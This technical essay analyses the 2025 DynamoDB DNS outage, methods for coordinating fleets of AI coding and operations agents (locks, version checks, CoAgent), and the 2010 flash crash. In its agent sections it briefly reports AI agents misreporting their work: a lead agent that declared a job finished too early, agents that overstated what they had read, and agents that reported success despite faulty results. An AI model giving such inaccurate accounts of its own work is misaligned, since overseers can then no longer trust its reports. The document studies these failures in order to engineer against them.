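Zhiyan's *Half the Internet Broken for 14 Hours* suggests instead that the enactors couldn't compare a new plan with an earlier one because they had no earlier one. That was a reasonable guess from Amazon's written summary, but Howard's explanation contradicts it.

Computer Enhance's *DynamoDB, Don't Leave Me Hanging!* argues that this inability to recover was the real bug. By Amazon's account, accidentally deleting the active plan by hand would have caused the same outage without any unlucky timing. The essay also questions why a missing plan should matter, since an enactor could copy the old name into the rollback record without looking up what it leads to. Amazon hasn't published the code needed to answer this. Howard agrees that the outage would have ended very quickly if the enactors had kept working. So although the overwrite made the addresses disappear, they stayed missing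 for more than two and a half hours because of the rollback code.

Engineers identified the DNS problem by 12:38 a.m. They had received hundreds of alarms and needed 15 minutes to find the one that pointed to the cause. Many of their repair tools relied on the enactors and therefore didn't work. The engineers restored the addresses by hand at 2:25 a.m., and customers could reconnect over the next 15 minutes as stored copies of the empty answer expired.

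### The enactors did have a lock

Amazon's summary says that one enactor can block another at the same endpoint, and Howard explains how. Some commentators nevertheless blame the outage on a lack of locking. Mohammed, in *The DynamoDB DNS Race Condition That Broke The Internet*, says the design barred enactors from coordinating through a locking service, and Zhiyan describes Route 53 as storage with no coordination. This reading is understandable because Amazon's summary also says the enactors operate "fully independently".

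Other Amazon services that use this pattern keep their locks in DynamoDB. The DynamoDB team couldn't do that, because the enactors might have to repair DynamoDB while it was down. They put the lock in Route 53 itself, as a text record at each endpoint that lists the enactor holding the lock and the lock's expiry time. An enactor begins every batch of changes by deleting this record, specifying the contents it expects, and writing it again with a new expiry time. If another enactor has taken the lock, the contents won't match, so the deletion fails and Route 53 rejects the whole batch.

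By Howard's account, the lock worked. It stopped two enactors from changing an endpoint at the same time, but it didn't compare their plans. The slow enactor held the lock legitimately when it installed plan 110. The lock also contributed to the delay, because an enactor that fails to get it waits before trying again. Normally the enactors take turns failing to get the lock, but this time one failed repeatedly and fell far behind.

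Surfing Complexity (2025) points out that the spare enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback record were all meant to make the system more reliable. Each also contributed to the outage. Without the clean-up, for example, plan 110 would have stayed in service until the next update replaced it.

### Twelve more hours

Restoring DynamoDB's addresses didn't restore EC2, the service through which Amazon rents out servers. Programs called DropletWorkflow Managers keep a lease on each of EC2's physical machines, and the lease expires unless the manager renews it with a check every few minutes. Those checks depend on DynamoDB, so leases had been running out since 11:48 p.m. Servers already running for customers were unaffected, but EC2 doesn't start new ones on a machine without a lease.

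At 2:25 a.m. the managers began to renew the leases on all these machines. There were so many that attempts timed out before the managers could complete them, and each failed attempt added another to the queue. Suppose a manager can process 100 machines a minute and an attempt expires after 5 minutes. If 10,000 machines are waiting, the manager renews the first 500, and the other attempts expire before it reaches them. If it still spends time on expired attempts and puts each one at the back of the queue, it makes no further progress.

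Amazon had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the managers, which emptied their queues. The managers had renewed every lease by 5:28 a.m. This moved the backlog to Network Manager, the system that gives new servers their network settings. From 6:21 a.m. Network Manager was so far behind that customers could start servers but not connect to them. It caught up at 10:36 a.m.

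Amazon's load balancers then ran health checks on new servers before the late settings had arrived, so working equipment failed the checks. The system repeatedly removed that equipment from DNS after a failed check and returned it after a successful one. This oscillation, caused by the delay, overloaded the health-check system. Its checks then ran late, which triggered an automatic failover that took whole groups of data centres out of service for some load balancers. Where the remaining capacity was too small, customers' connections failed.

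Engineers switched off the automatic failover at 9:36 a.m., which brought the healthy capacity back and ended the connection errors. They turned it back on at 2:09 p.m., after EC2 had recovered. Failed health checks had also led Amazon's software to terminate servers used by Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, while replacements were still hard to start. Amazon's software had done similar damage during Datadog's outage in 2023.

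### The gap between checking and acting

The slow enactor correctly found that Plan 110 was newer than the plan in use, but this was no longer true by the time it acted on the result. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, and the outdated result is a stale read. An AI agent leaves the same kind of gap between checking and acting, often for minutes, while it reasons about what it has read.

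Two programmers used Amazon's summary to build small models of the system and locate the gap. *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker* (Younas, 2025) uses a program that checks every possible order of events, as Kivi does for Kubernetes. The program found a sequence in which the slow enactor installs plan 3 after the fast one has installed plan 4, and the fast one then deletes plan 3. For *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025), Demirbas had ChatGPT translate this model into another modelling language. The failure couldn't occur in the translation because it treated an enactor's whole job as one uninterrupted action. The failure returned when Demirbas split the job into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up.

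Younas therefore fixed the model by making the steps uninterruptible. That is easy in a model, but at Amazon it would mean locking every endpoint until the slowest update finished. Howard's team had considered locks that cover several endpoints but rejected them as too complicated.

Ordinary testing would probably not have exposed the flaw, since Howard says a test could run a million times without hitting this sequence. Amazon built its own model only after the outage, and found that the original design was correct. Small later changes to the code had introduced the flaw, so a model made at the design stage would not have caught it either.

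### Leases, fencing and a check at the moment of writing

If a program crashes while holding a simple lock, it can block every other program forever. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed claims that expire after a set time, originally to keep copies of files consistent. A shorter lease lets other programs continue sooner after a crash, but the holder has to renew it more often. The expiry time in Amazon's lock record serves the same purpose.

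Leases create a problem of their own, because a holder can be slow without having crashed. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes a program that takes a lease on a file and then pauses, perhaps because its memory manager has stopped it to free up space. Such pauses have sometimes lasted minutes. If the lease expires during the pause, a second program can take it and change the file, and the first will overwrite that change when it resumes. Checking the lease just before writing doesn't prevent this, since the program can pause between the check and the write. The network can also delay a write that the program sent before its lease expired. In an incident at GitHub, messages took about 90 seconds to arrive.

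The solution is for the storage to check each write. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes how this works at Google. When a program takes a lock, it gets a number that counts how many times the lock has changed hands. The program sends this number with each write, and the file server rejects the write if the number is lower than the current one. Kleppmann calls this number a fencing token. If the paused program has token 33 and its successor has written with token 34, the storage rejects the write with 33, however late it arrives. This works only if the numbers always increase and the storage checks them on every write.

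To prevent the outage, Amazon's system needed to compare the numbers of the plans. Numbering the lock's holders would not have helped, because the slow enactor took the lock on the main endpoint after the fast one had used it, and so would have had the higher token. Amazon's lock already rejected writes from an enactor that had lost its claim.

That comparison has to be part of the write itself, or there will still be a gap, though a shorter one, between the check and the write. Some storage systems support this directly. Willison, in *Leader Election With S3 Conditional Writes*, describes a feature Amazon added to its file storage service in 2024 that makes a write fail if someone else has already created the file. Route 53's all-or-nothing batches could protect plans in a similar way. An enactor would read the current plan's number from a text record and stop if it was higher than its own.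 Otherwise it would install its plan in a batch that also deleted that exact record, so the batch would fail if another enactor had changed the number in the meantime.

Zhiyan's proposal that the data store should reject old plans is therefore sound, even though the enactors did have a lock. It would complicate deliberate rollbacks, because an engineer would have to reissue the old plan under a new number, but the new number would also protect the plan from the clean-up.

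### What Amazon changed

Amazon had switched off the planner and enactors worldwide by 5:38 a.m. on 20 October, because the same accident could have happened in any region. The existing addresses stayed in place, and DynamoDB had enough spare capacity to run without new plans for a while. Engineers had a fix by 22 October, installed it in the first region by 24 October and had the automation running again everywhere by 28 October. AWS also promised further protection against incorrect plans, but neither its summary nor Howard's talk explains how the new code prevents the overwrite.

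For the later failures, AWS announced three changes:

- A load balancer will have a limit on how much capacity it can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover.
- EC2's data propagation systems will restrict incoming work according to the length of the queue.
- A new set of tests will exercise the lease managers' recovery.

The limit on removals resembles the one Reddit gave its autoscaler after 2016. It leaves more servers running when the health checks are wrong, but it doesn't make the checks more accurate.

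Howard's team is also dividing DynamoDB into isolated parts, each with its own DNS name, planner and enactors, so that a bad update won't affect a whole region. This depends on customers updating their software to use new addresses. The team is less sure about sending routine changes through a slow channel and reserving a fast one for emergencies. Most plans came from routine changes that could have waited for hours, and with fewer plans the slow enactor would never have fallen so far behind. But a rarely used emergency channel may be broken when engineers need it, whereas every routine update tests the existing channel.

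## Locks, version checks and fixed order for language-model agents

Amazon's slow enactor acted on a check that was no longer valid. Databases have long protected programs from this mistake. They group a program's reads and writes into a transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. The goal is a serial outcome, one that running the transactions one after another could also have produced. Locking and version checks can each achieve this, and engineers have tried both on fleets of agents.

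### Built for milliseconds

Suppose a team has $1,000 left in its cloud budget. One program tries to reserve $600 and another $500. If both read the balance before either updates it, both checks pass, and together they reserve $1,100.

With locking, a program locks each object before using it and keeps all its locks until it finishes. Several programs can hold a read lock on the same object, but a writer needs the object to itself. If both programs hold a read lock on the balance and need to write to it, each waits for the other to finish and neither can proceed. This is called a deadlock. The database breaks it by cancelling one program, undoing its writes and restarting it.

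With version checks, programs take no locks. Each program keeps its planned writes in a private buffer until it finishes. The database then checks whether anything the program read has since changed. If nothing has, the database installs the writes; otherwise it discards them and the program starts again. A simpler version check covers only the object the program is about to write.

Both methods assume short transactions. A lock that each program holds for 5 milliseconds can change hands 200 times a second, but if each holder is an agent that reasons for five minutes, it changes hands 12 times an hour. Restarts become costly just as quickly. If other programs change something a task has read once every *m* minutes on average, at random times, a task that takes *t* minutes and restarts after each failed check needs on average

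attempts = e^(t/m)

If the data a task relies on changes about once every ten minutes, a database transaction almost always succeeds the first time, but a ten-minute agent task needs an average of 2.7 attempts and a thirty-minute task needs 20. Lyu and colleagues point out that agents make this worse by reading widely, because a change to any file an agent has read can invalidate its work.

Both methods also need a way to hold back or reverse writes. A database has one, but a running cluster has no private buffer, and an agent often has to see the effect of one change before choosing the next. Yang and colleagues conclude that neither method is better in general. The choice depends on how often agents conflict and on whether waiting or repeating work is worse.

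### Cursor's shared file

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, tried both methods while its agents built a web browser. In a January 2026 post, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes a first design in which all agents had equal roles. They coordinated through a shared file, where each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock on the file was supposed to stop two agents from claiming the same task.

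Agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it. Some failed while holding it, tried to take it when they already had it, or changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three. *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin's later account, gives the figure as one to three and adds that more prompting didn't help. Agents also rarely used a tool that let them wait for another agent's work.

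This can happen even if every agent handles the lock correctly. If each agent needs the lock for a fraction *s* of its working time, not counting time spent waiting, the fleet can do at most the work of 1/*s* agents. A limit of two or three means that agents held the lock for a third to a half of their working time. Twenty agents could all stay busy only if each held it for no more than a twentieth of that time.

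The forgotten and ignored locks are a separate problem. Database software takes and releases locks for a program, but Cursor's agents had to do this themselves by following instructions. A lease would have released the forgotten locks, and a file that rejected writes from any agent without the lock would have stopped the agents that ignored it.

Cursor next replaced the lock with a version check. Agents could read the file freely, but a write failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was simpler and more robust, though Lin says it "didn't eliminate confusion". Agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and work continued for long periods without progress. Lin blames the lack of hierarchy, which left no agent responsible for the whole project. The version check may have contributed, since a small edit is less likely to be rejected than a large one.

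The design that scaled gave agents different roles. Planners divide the project into tasks and can appoint subplanners for parts of it. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the code, without communicating with other workers, and then reports to the planner that assigned the task. Cursor adopted this design after two others failed. One made the whole fleet wait for the slowest worker, and the other gave a single lead agent so many duties that it stopped delegating and declared the job finished too early. The final system ran for a week without intervention and peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved code changes) an hour.

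It achieved this speed partly by checking less. Cursor had added an agent that reviewed and merged everyone's changes, but removed it when hundreds of workers had to queue for it. Requiring every commit to be free of errors also failed, because one typo could halt the fleet while many agents got in each other's way rushing to fix it. Cursor now tolerates a small, steady number of errors and recommends a clean-up before release.

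All of this is Cursor's own account. The company changed models, prompts and roles along the way, and reports no runs that differed only in how the agents coordinated. The locking failures are believable because Lin describes specific faults that engineers could see in the logs. It is less certain that dividing the roles made the final system work.

A later experiment supports that doubt. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compares the browser project's system with a newer one. Both used planners and workers, and both had to rebuild the database SQLite from its manual with the same models and time limit. With the model Grok 4.5, the old system produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts (clashes between changes to the same code) before Cursor paused it in its second hour, while the new one had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. In the old run, 1,173 agents edited the most contested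 file, which collected 7,771 conflicts, compared with 47 for the worst file in the new run.

Lin found that workers handled merge conflicts badly, either overwriting the other agent's change or abandoning their own. In the new system, a neutral agent resolves the conflict. Prompts require planners to let only one branch of the work settle each design question, so that two planners don't unknowingly build the same thing in different ways. To keep planners from making conflicting edits to the same files, agents record design decisions in shared documents, and a reconciler merges documents that contradict each other. When a file grows too large, the system blocks changes to it while another agent splits it up. This is also a lock, but the system holds it and workers can't ignore it. Cursor introduced these and other changes together, so the comparison shows that the new system is better but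 not which change mattered most.

### Claims on tasks

A lock can work well if it covers less and doesn't depend on an agent's discipline. When a team of Claude agents built a C compiler, each agent worked in its own copy of the code. According to Anthropic, an agent claimed a task by adding a text file named after the task to a shared folder. Git, the project's version control system, rejects changes from an out-of-date copy, so an agent that tried to claim a task that was already taken had to fetch the other agent's claim first, and then chose a different task. The team had no orchestrating agent (InfoQ, 2026).

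In this scheme, an agent that fails to release its lock blocks only one task, whereas Cursor's lock could stop every agent. Git's version check also decides which agent gets the task, so the agents don't have to agree on that. Anthropic says merge conflicts were frequent but Claude could resolve them, which differs from Cursor's experience with its workers. Anthropic doesn't say how many conflicts there were or how many resolutions were wrong.

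*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) let up to five agents edit one document at the same time without locks. It used conflict-free replicated data types, which merge simultaneous edits by fixed rules so that every copy ends up the same whatever order the edits arrive in. To claim a task, an agent writes its name next to it, waits 50 milliseconds and reads the entry again. If another agent wrote at the same moment, the rules keep only one name, and the agent whose name is missing looks for another task.

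This guarantees one agent per task only if competing claims arrive during the wait. Pugachev reports a median update delay of 50 milliseconds and a 95th percentile of 200 milliseconds, so two agents could sometimes each treat its own claim as the winner. A longer wait would add very little to the time a model takes to write code.

In 600 runs on six small web programming tasks, all copies of the document converged and no merge failed. But the merged code could still be wrong, for example if two agents declared the same variable. Pugachev inspected 60 runs by hand and estimates that 5% to 10% had such conflicts. The paper also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which don't fit that estimate, so the true rate is unclear.

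Working in parallel made three of the tasks faster, by up to 21.1%, and three slower, by up to 39.4%. On the three slower tasks, the parallel agents wrote 82% to 189% more code than a sequential run did. Each agent seems to have added its own optimizations and safety checks to its part. The agents held no locks, so waiting for each other can't explain the slowdown.

### A separate workspace for each agent

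The compiler agents and Cursor's workers each had their own copy of the code, but neither experiment tested what difference that made. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) tested this by comparing separate workspaces with a shared one. A manager agent divided a project among several engineer agents and assigned a task only when the work it depended on was finished. When engineers had separate workspaces, the manager merged their finished changes into the main version. If a merge failed, the engineer who had submitted the change fetched the latest version and resolved the conflict. When all engineers shared one workspace, the manager told them to stay out of each other's files.

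The tests used Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two benchmarks. In PaperBench, agents write the code behind a research paper, and in Commit0-Lite, they complete Python libraries from a skeleton.

| Arrangement | PaperBench score | Commit0-Lite score |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 57.2% | 53.1% |
| Several agents, shared workspace | 55.5% | 56.1% |
| Several agents, separate workspaces | 63.3% | 59.1% |

On PaperBench, the agents in a shared workspace did worse than a single agent. Geng and Neubig suggest that the manager couldn't separate the engineers' work cleanly because it had to infer the project's structure from the paper. Commit0-Lite supplies the files and tests, and there the instructions were enough for some improvement. Yang and colleagues cite the PaperBench result, 63.3% against 55.5%, as evidence that concurrency control matters. The corresponding gap on Commit0-Lite is only three points.

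The team with separate workspaces got better scores, but it cost twice as much as one agent on PaperBench and over four times as much on Commit0-Lite. It also took 15% longer on PaperBench and 2.3 times as long on Commit0-Lite, partly because the manager merged and tested changes one at a time. On Commit0-Lite, four engineers did better than two, but eight did worse than four.

Separate workspaces postpone conflicts until the merge, and a merge can miss some of them. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one agent writes a program that calls the function `f_A` in another file, while a second agent renames that function to `func_A`. The agents have edited different files, so git merges their changes without reporting a conflict, and the program breaks. Running the tests after each merge would probably catch this. But an agent that operates a live cluster has no second copy to work in and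 often no tests to run.

### Two correct jobs and a faulty copy

The trial release that Lyu and colleagues recorded shows how little it helps to keep agents' writes apart. Agent A had to find every service with a wrong software image and restore the right one. Agent B had to create a trial copy of one service, called geo, with the same image as the original. The run went as follows:

1. A lists the services and finds three with the wrong image, including geo.
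2. At 4.5 seconds, B reads geo's image, which is still the faulty one.
3. At 6.1 seconds, B creates the trial copy with that image.
4. At 8.2 seconds, A repairs the three services on its list.

The trial copy still has the faulty image. A's final check listed it, but A decided it wasn't part of the incident. Nobody would have noticed until the copy started receiving customer traffic.

Running the agents one after the other, in either order, would have prevented this. If A had gone first, B would have copied a repaired image. If B had gone first, A would have found four faulty services and repaired them all. A version check on the written object would have missed the error, because the agents wrote to different objects and the error lay in what they had read.

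Lyu and colleagues repeated the case with locks on everything the agents read or wrote, with version checks on everything they read, and with their own system, CoAgent.

| Method | Time (seconds) | Trial copy's image | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 | correct | |
| No coordination | 31.8 | faulty | Both agents reported success |
| Locks | 53.1 | correct | Deadlock; B was suspended for about 21 seconds and started over |
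| Version checks | 63.7 | correct | B failed its check and lost about 32 seconds of work |
| CoAgent | 32.8 | correct | B changed one setting |

Locks and version checks both produced the right result, but they took longer than running the agents one after the other. Both agents began by reading the whole cluster, so with locks, each soon held a read lock on something the other needed to change. With version checks, B had to redo all its work, although only the image was out of date.

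### Tracking what agents read

To check whether the texts an agent read have changed, a system needs a record of them. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes software that builds this record from agents' web requests. The software stores shared texts and logs each one an agent fetches, along with its version. When the agent submits a change, the software rejects it if any other text in the log has since changed. The agent then fetches the new version and tries again. The agent needs no coordination code and can't forget to take a lock.

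In one test, four agents designed a data pipeline, each writing one part of the design and reading all four. With the version check turned off, 590 of 639 accepted changes relied on an outdated version of some part, compared with none of 638 when it was on. The check rejected about 15 changes for every 16 it accepted, so agents had to submit each change about twice on average.

It is less clear whether the designs improved, because Khan didn't measure their quality in that test. In another test, where agents also wrote separate texts, a language model judged the results coherent whether or not the agents had read outdated versions. When all agents wrote to one text, the final text contradicted itself in every run with the check, compared with 85.6% of runs without it. Retrying preserved every agent's contribution, including conflicting ones, whereas without the check most were overwritten.

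S-Bus also misses some of what agents rely on. In a test on programming tasks, 73.9% of the agents' references to shared texts had no matching request, because agents often work from what is already in their context. Keeping the log for a whole session covered nearly all the texts that agents said they had used, but agents overstated what they had used. S-Bus would probably have missed the faulty trial copy too. B's reading of geo's image was still current when B created the copy, and A's list became outdated because a new object appeared, a kind of change S-Bus doesn't track.

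Version checks add less overhead than locks when conflicts are rare or an agent can repair its work without starting again. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, compared the methods in 1,800 sessions with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Version checks increased the number of tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) by about 8% on one of three workloads, with no clear increase on the other two. Locks multiplied the number of tokens by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 with Claude.

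The same paper reproduces a conflict in ByteDance's widely used application deer-flow, where one agent's update silently overwrote another's. A version check on the written object is enough to prevent this kind of error, called a lost update.

### Why notices need a direction

CoAgent relies on agents' ability to judge whether a change matters and repair only the affected part of their work, which ordinary database programs can't do. For example, an agent can carry on if another agent adds a line to a log file it once read. This suggests a simple protocol in which every agent writes immediately and the system notifies every agent that has read the changed object.

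Lyu and colleagues show with a small example that such a protocol may never finish. Agent A has to set *x* to half of *y*, written x ← y/2, and agent B has to set *y* to half of *x*, written y ← x/2. Let both numbers start at 16. If A goes first, the result is *x* = 8 and *y* = 4. If B goes first, it is *y* = 8 and *x* = 4. Either would be a correct serial outcome. With notices in both directions, this happens instead:

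| Step | Who writes | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | A | 8 | 16 |
| 2 | B | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | A, notified that *y* has changed | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | B, notified that *x* has changed | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | A, notified that *y* has changed | 0.5 | 1 |

Each correction invalidates the other agent's work, so the numbers keep shrinking. This is a livelock, in which the parties keep undoing each other's work without finishing. Better judgement wouldn't help, because every notice is relevant and every correction is right.

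CoAgent prevents a circle of corrections by giving each agent a fixed rank before the work starts. The ranks define the serial order that the final result has to match, and notices go only from lower ranks to higher ones. Suppose A has rank 1 and B has rank 2, but B acts first. B reads *x* = 16 and sets *y* to 8. When A reads *y*, CoAgent returns 16, because A shouldn't see the work of an agent ranked after it. A sets *x* to 8 and is done. B receives a notice that *x* is now 8, changes *y* to 4 and is done too. The result is the same as if A had gone first. The order of customers and providers rules out unstable preferences among internet routers in much the same way.

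Writes can also arrive in the wrong order. Suppose a service has 3 copies, A has to set the number to 5, and B has to add 2 to the current number. In rank order, A writes first and the result is 7. If B writes first, the number goes from 3 to 5, and A's late write leaves it at 5, so B's addition is lost. CoAgent therefore undoes B's addition, applies A's write and then reapplies the addition. If B's task had been to set the number to 9, CoAgent would record A's late write without applying it, since B's write would have replaced it.

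To make this possible, every tool prepares an undo action before it writes. A tool that deletes a database, for example, first saves a copy. Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email or making a payment. CoAgent blocks these until all lower-ranked agents have finished.

In the trial-copy case, A ranked before B. When A repaired geo, CoAgent notified B that the image had changed. B reread the image and corrected the copy with one command, 6.4 seconds after A's repair. Under version checks, restarting and repeating the work took about 29 seconds.

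### Ten conflicts on purpose

Lyu and colleagues took five tasks from a simulated office and five from a benchmark of cloud repairs. They wrote a second task to conflict with each one, then ran each pair ten times per method with the model DeepSeek v4 flash. A trial passed if its result matched that of running the two tasks one after the other, in either order.

| Method | Speed compared with serial | Token cost compared with serial | Other results |
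|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | about 1.5 times | about the same | 13% of trials passed |
| Locks | 1.04 times | higher | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Version checks | 0.93 times | 1.83 times | 0.95 restarts per trial |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | 1.15 times | Pass rate about 5% below serial |

Two agents can't be twice as fast as one here, because the pair has to wait for the slower task. Without coordination, the speed gain was about 50%, and CoAgent kept roughly four fifths of it. Locks and version checks gave far more reliable results than no coordination, but they either lost nearly all of the speed gain or made the pair slower than one agent.

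The tests behind these figures were hard on the older methods because every pair was designed to conflict, and an agent that lost a deadlock or failed its version check had to restart its whole task. Khan found a much smaller overhead for version checks, but on workloads that included one with few conflicts. An operator whose agents rarely touch the same things would gain less from CoAgent than the table suggests.

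But conflicts become more common as a fleet grows. Yang and colleagues argue that with enough agents a conflict is almost certain, however good the model. If each pair of agents independently has a 1% chance of conflicting, the chance of at least one conflict is 36% in a fleet of ten and 85% in a fleet of twenty. Lyu and colleagues tested only pairs of agents, so their results don't show how well CoAgent works when one agent receives notices from nineteen others.

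### What CoAgent takes for granted

CoAgent's guarantee of a serial outcome depends first on every tool listing what it reads and writes, and on agents changing shared state only through such tools. That rules out an unrestricted command line, which most coding and operations agents now use. CoAgent instead has a separate agent that writes new tools on request and can read everything on the target system but change nothing there. Over 71 cloud repair tasks, it built 25 tools. Agents with these tools solved 63 of the tasks, compared with 45 for agents with a command line. The tools evidently helped, but the test covered single tasks and did not include agents in conflict.

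A declaration can also be incomplete, because one change to a Kubernetes object may cause controllers to change several others. Autoscalers and human engineers also make changes without going through CoAgent. Such changes trigger no notice, so agents that share a cluster with ordinary controllers could still act on stale reads.

The undo actions also have to work. Restoring a service's previous image is easy, but it doesn't recall responses already sent to customers. Rank order also causes problems when tasks are long. If the agent with rank 1 works for six hours, an agent with a higher rank number that finished in ten minutes may still receive a notice and have to reopen its work. Any payments it has to make must wait the full six hours.

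The protocol also assumes that agents judge notices correctly, but they misjudged them in 5% of trials. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to do better. If every conflict carried the same 5% risk, a job with ten conflicts would have a 40% chance of at least one misjudgement. Unlike a failed version check, a misjudged notice triggers no error, because the agent carries on and reports success.

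Finally, the tasks have to make sense in any order. The tasks given to the three Claude agents, to rewrite one backend in Go, Rust and TypeScript respectively, didn't meet this condition. CoAgent could have produced a valid serial outcome in which each agent replaced the previous rewrite, leaving the backend in the language of the agent with the highest rank.

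## The 2010 flash crash and automatic trading halts

Locks and version checks examine one change at a time, so they would have caught little on 6 May 2010. Almost every trade in the American markets that day matched a willing buyer with a willing seller, and the harm came from how fast the trades followed each other. The Dow Jones index of thirty large companies lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. No economic news explained either move. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) note in *The Flash Crash* that the day's opening and closing prices do not show the crash.

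### From the first sale to the recovery

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, reconstructed the day in a joint report. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) quote it at length in another paper called *The Flash Crash*. The report's account starts with a mutual fund company that owned shares and wanted protection against a fall in their price. The company decided to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, so selling them would earn the company money if shares fell.

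The company sold the contracts through a program. Each minute, the program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly the sale would finish. An earlier sale of the same size had taken the company more than five hours, according to the regulators, but this one took about 20 minutes.

| Time (p.m., Eastern) | Event |
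|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 | Prices begin to fall steeply |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | With futures down about 5% and fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders left, the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and futures prices steady and then climb |
| 2:49 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, at $39.98 three minutes earlier, trade at one cent |
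| 3:08 | Futures are nearly back to their earlier level |

The worst prices for individual shares came after the futures had begun to recover. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop if prices moved too far. Once those systems stopped, the remaining offers to buy included placeholders at one cent a share that nobody had expected to use. Similar placeholders among the offers to sell led Apple to trade briefly at almost $100,000 a share. In twenty minutes, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels, and many of these trades filled small investors' orders.

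### How resale sped up the selling

Trading volume looks like a sensible guide to how much a market can absorb, because a busy market usually has more buyers. But volume also rises when the same contracts change hands repeatedly. Fast traders are firms whose computers buy and sell all day and rarely hold much for long, and on 6 May they and the program formed a loop:

1. The program sells contracts to fast traders.
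2. The fast traders resell them, often to other fast traders, who do the same.
3. Each resale adds to the market's volume.
4. The program measures the higher volume and sells more contracts in the next minute, which returns the market to step 1.

Kyle (2014), a co-author of Kirilenko's, describes this loop outright in the slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*. Its strength depends on how often a contract is resold. Suppose other traders exchange V contracts a minute whatever the program does, and each contract the program sells changes hands k times before someone keeps it, counting the first sale. If the program sells S contracts a minute, total volume is V + kS, and the program sells 9% of that in the next minute. Its pace settles at

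S = 0.09 × V / (1 − 0.09 × k)

provided that the loop gain, 0.09 × k, is below 1. With V at 20,000 contracts a minute, the program's pace would be:

| Times each contract changes hands | Loop gain | Contracts the program sells per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 1,978 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 3,273 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 18,000 |
| 12 | 1.08 | keeps growing |

Futures contracts are interchangeable, so nobody can follow one through its resales and measure k. The program's actual pace gives only a rough idea of it. On the three days before the crash, the market traded about 99 E-minis a second on average. At that rate, a program following the 9% rule would sell around 530 contracts a minute and take well over two hours to sell 75,000. On 6 May, the program sold about 35,000 in its first 13 minutes, roughly five times as fast. Resale doesn't explain all of the difference, because investors were already nervous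 and volume over the whole day was more than double the earlier average.

Stop orders created a second loop. Many investors leave these standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. A fall triggers some of them, the resulting sales push the price down further, and that triggers more. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, had built its automatic pause to interrupt this loop. The pause starts when filling the waiting stop orders would move the price by more than 6 index points, about half a percent.

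### The dispute over the cause

The regulators attributed the crash to a very large sale, made without regard to price, when buyers were already scarce. Much of the public argument was instead about the fast traders. In a draft paper, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by how they responded to the selling.

The version published in 2017 is more cautious. It identifies sixteen fast-trading accounts and compares their second-by-second behaviour during the crash with their behaviour over the previous three days. The relationship between their holdings and the price stayed much the same as prices fell. The accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, or 6,000 when combined with the slower market makers, who also make money by buying from sellers and selling to buyers. Meanwhile, longer-term investors sold about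 30,000 more contracts than other longer-term investors bought. Kirilenko and colleagues decline to infer causes from these findings, because prices and holdings influence each other.

This finding doesn't clear the fast traders of blame, since an unchanged habit can do more damage on a bad day. They also tended to buy as prices rose and sell as they fell on ordinary days. Just before the pause on 6 May, they sold about 2,000 contracts as prices dropped sharply. The market makers held their contracts until after the pause.

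Traders who link markets took most of the surplus contracts. They buy futures where these are cheap and sell the corresponding shares elsewhere, so a large seller in one market can indirectly reach buyers in all of them. Menkveld (2017), in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, argues that these links weakened on 6 May, so the seller could reach only local buyers. Seconds before the crash, prices for the same share on different exchanges moved unusually far apart, and INSEAD Knowledge reports that the shares whose links failed first were also the first to crash. This order fits the theory, but approaching trouble could have caused both the price gaps and the crash. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive" in the published paper.

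In April 2015, the CFTC (2015) alleged that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had contributed to the conditions behind the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel to give a false impression of supply or demand. Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud in November 2016. In a settlement the CFTC (2016) announced the same day, he admitted manipulating the E-mini's price on at least twelve days, including 6 May 2010, and faced more than $38 million in penalties. He had made at least $12.8 million from the scheme, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. The Los Angeles Times (2020) reported in *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* that a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after prosecutors praised his help in catching others.

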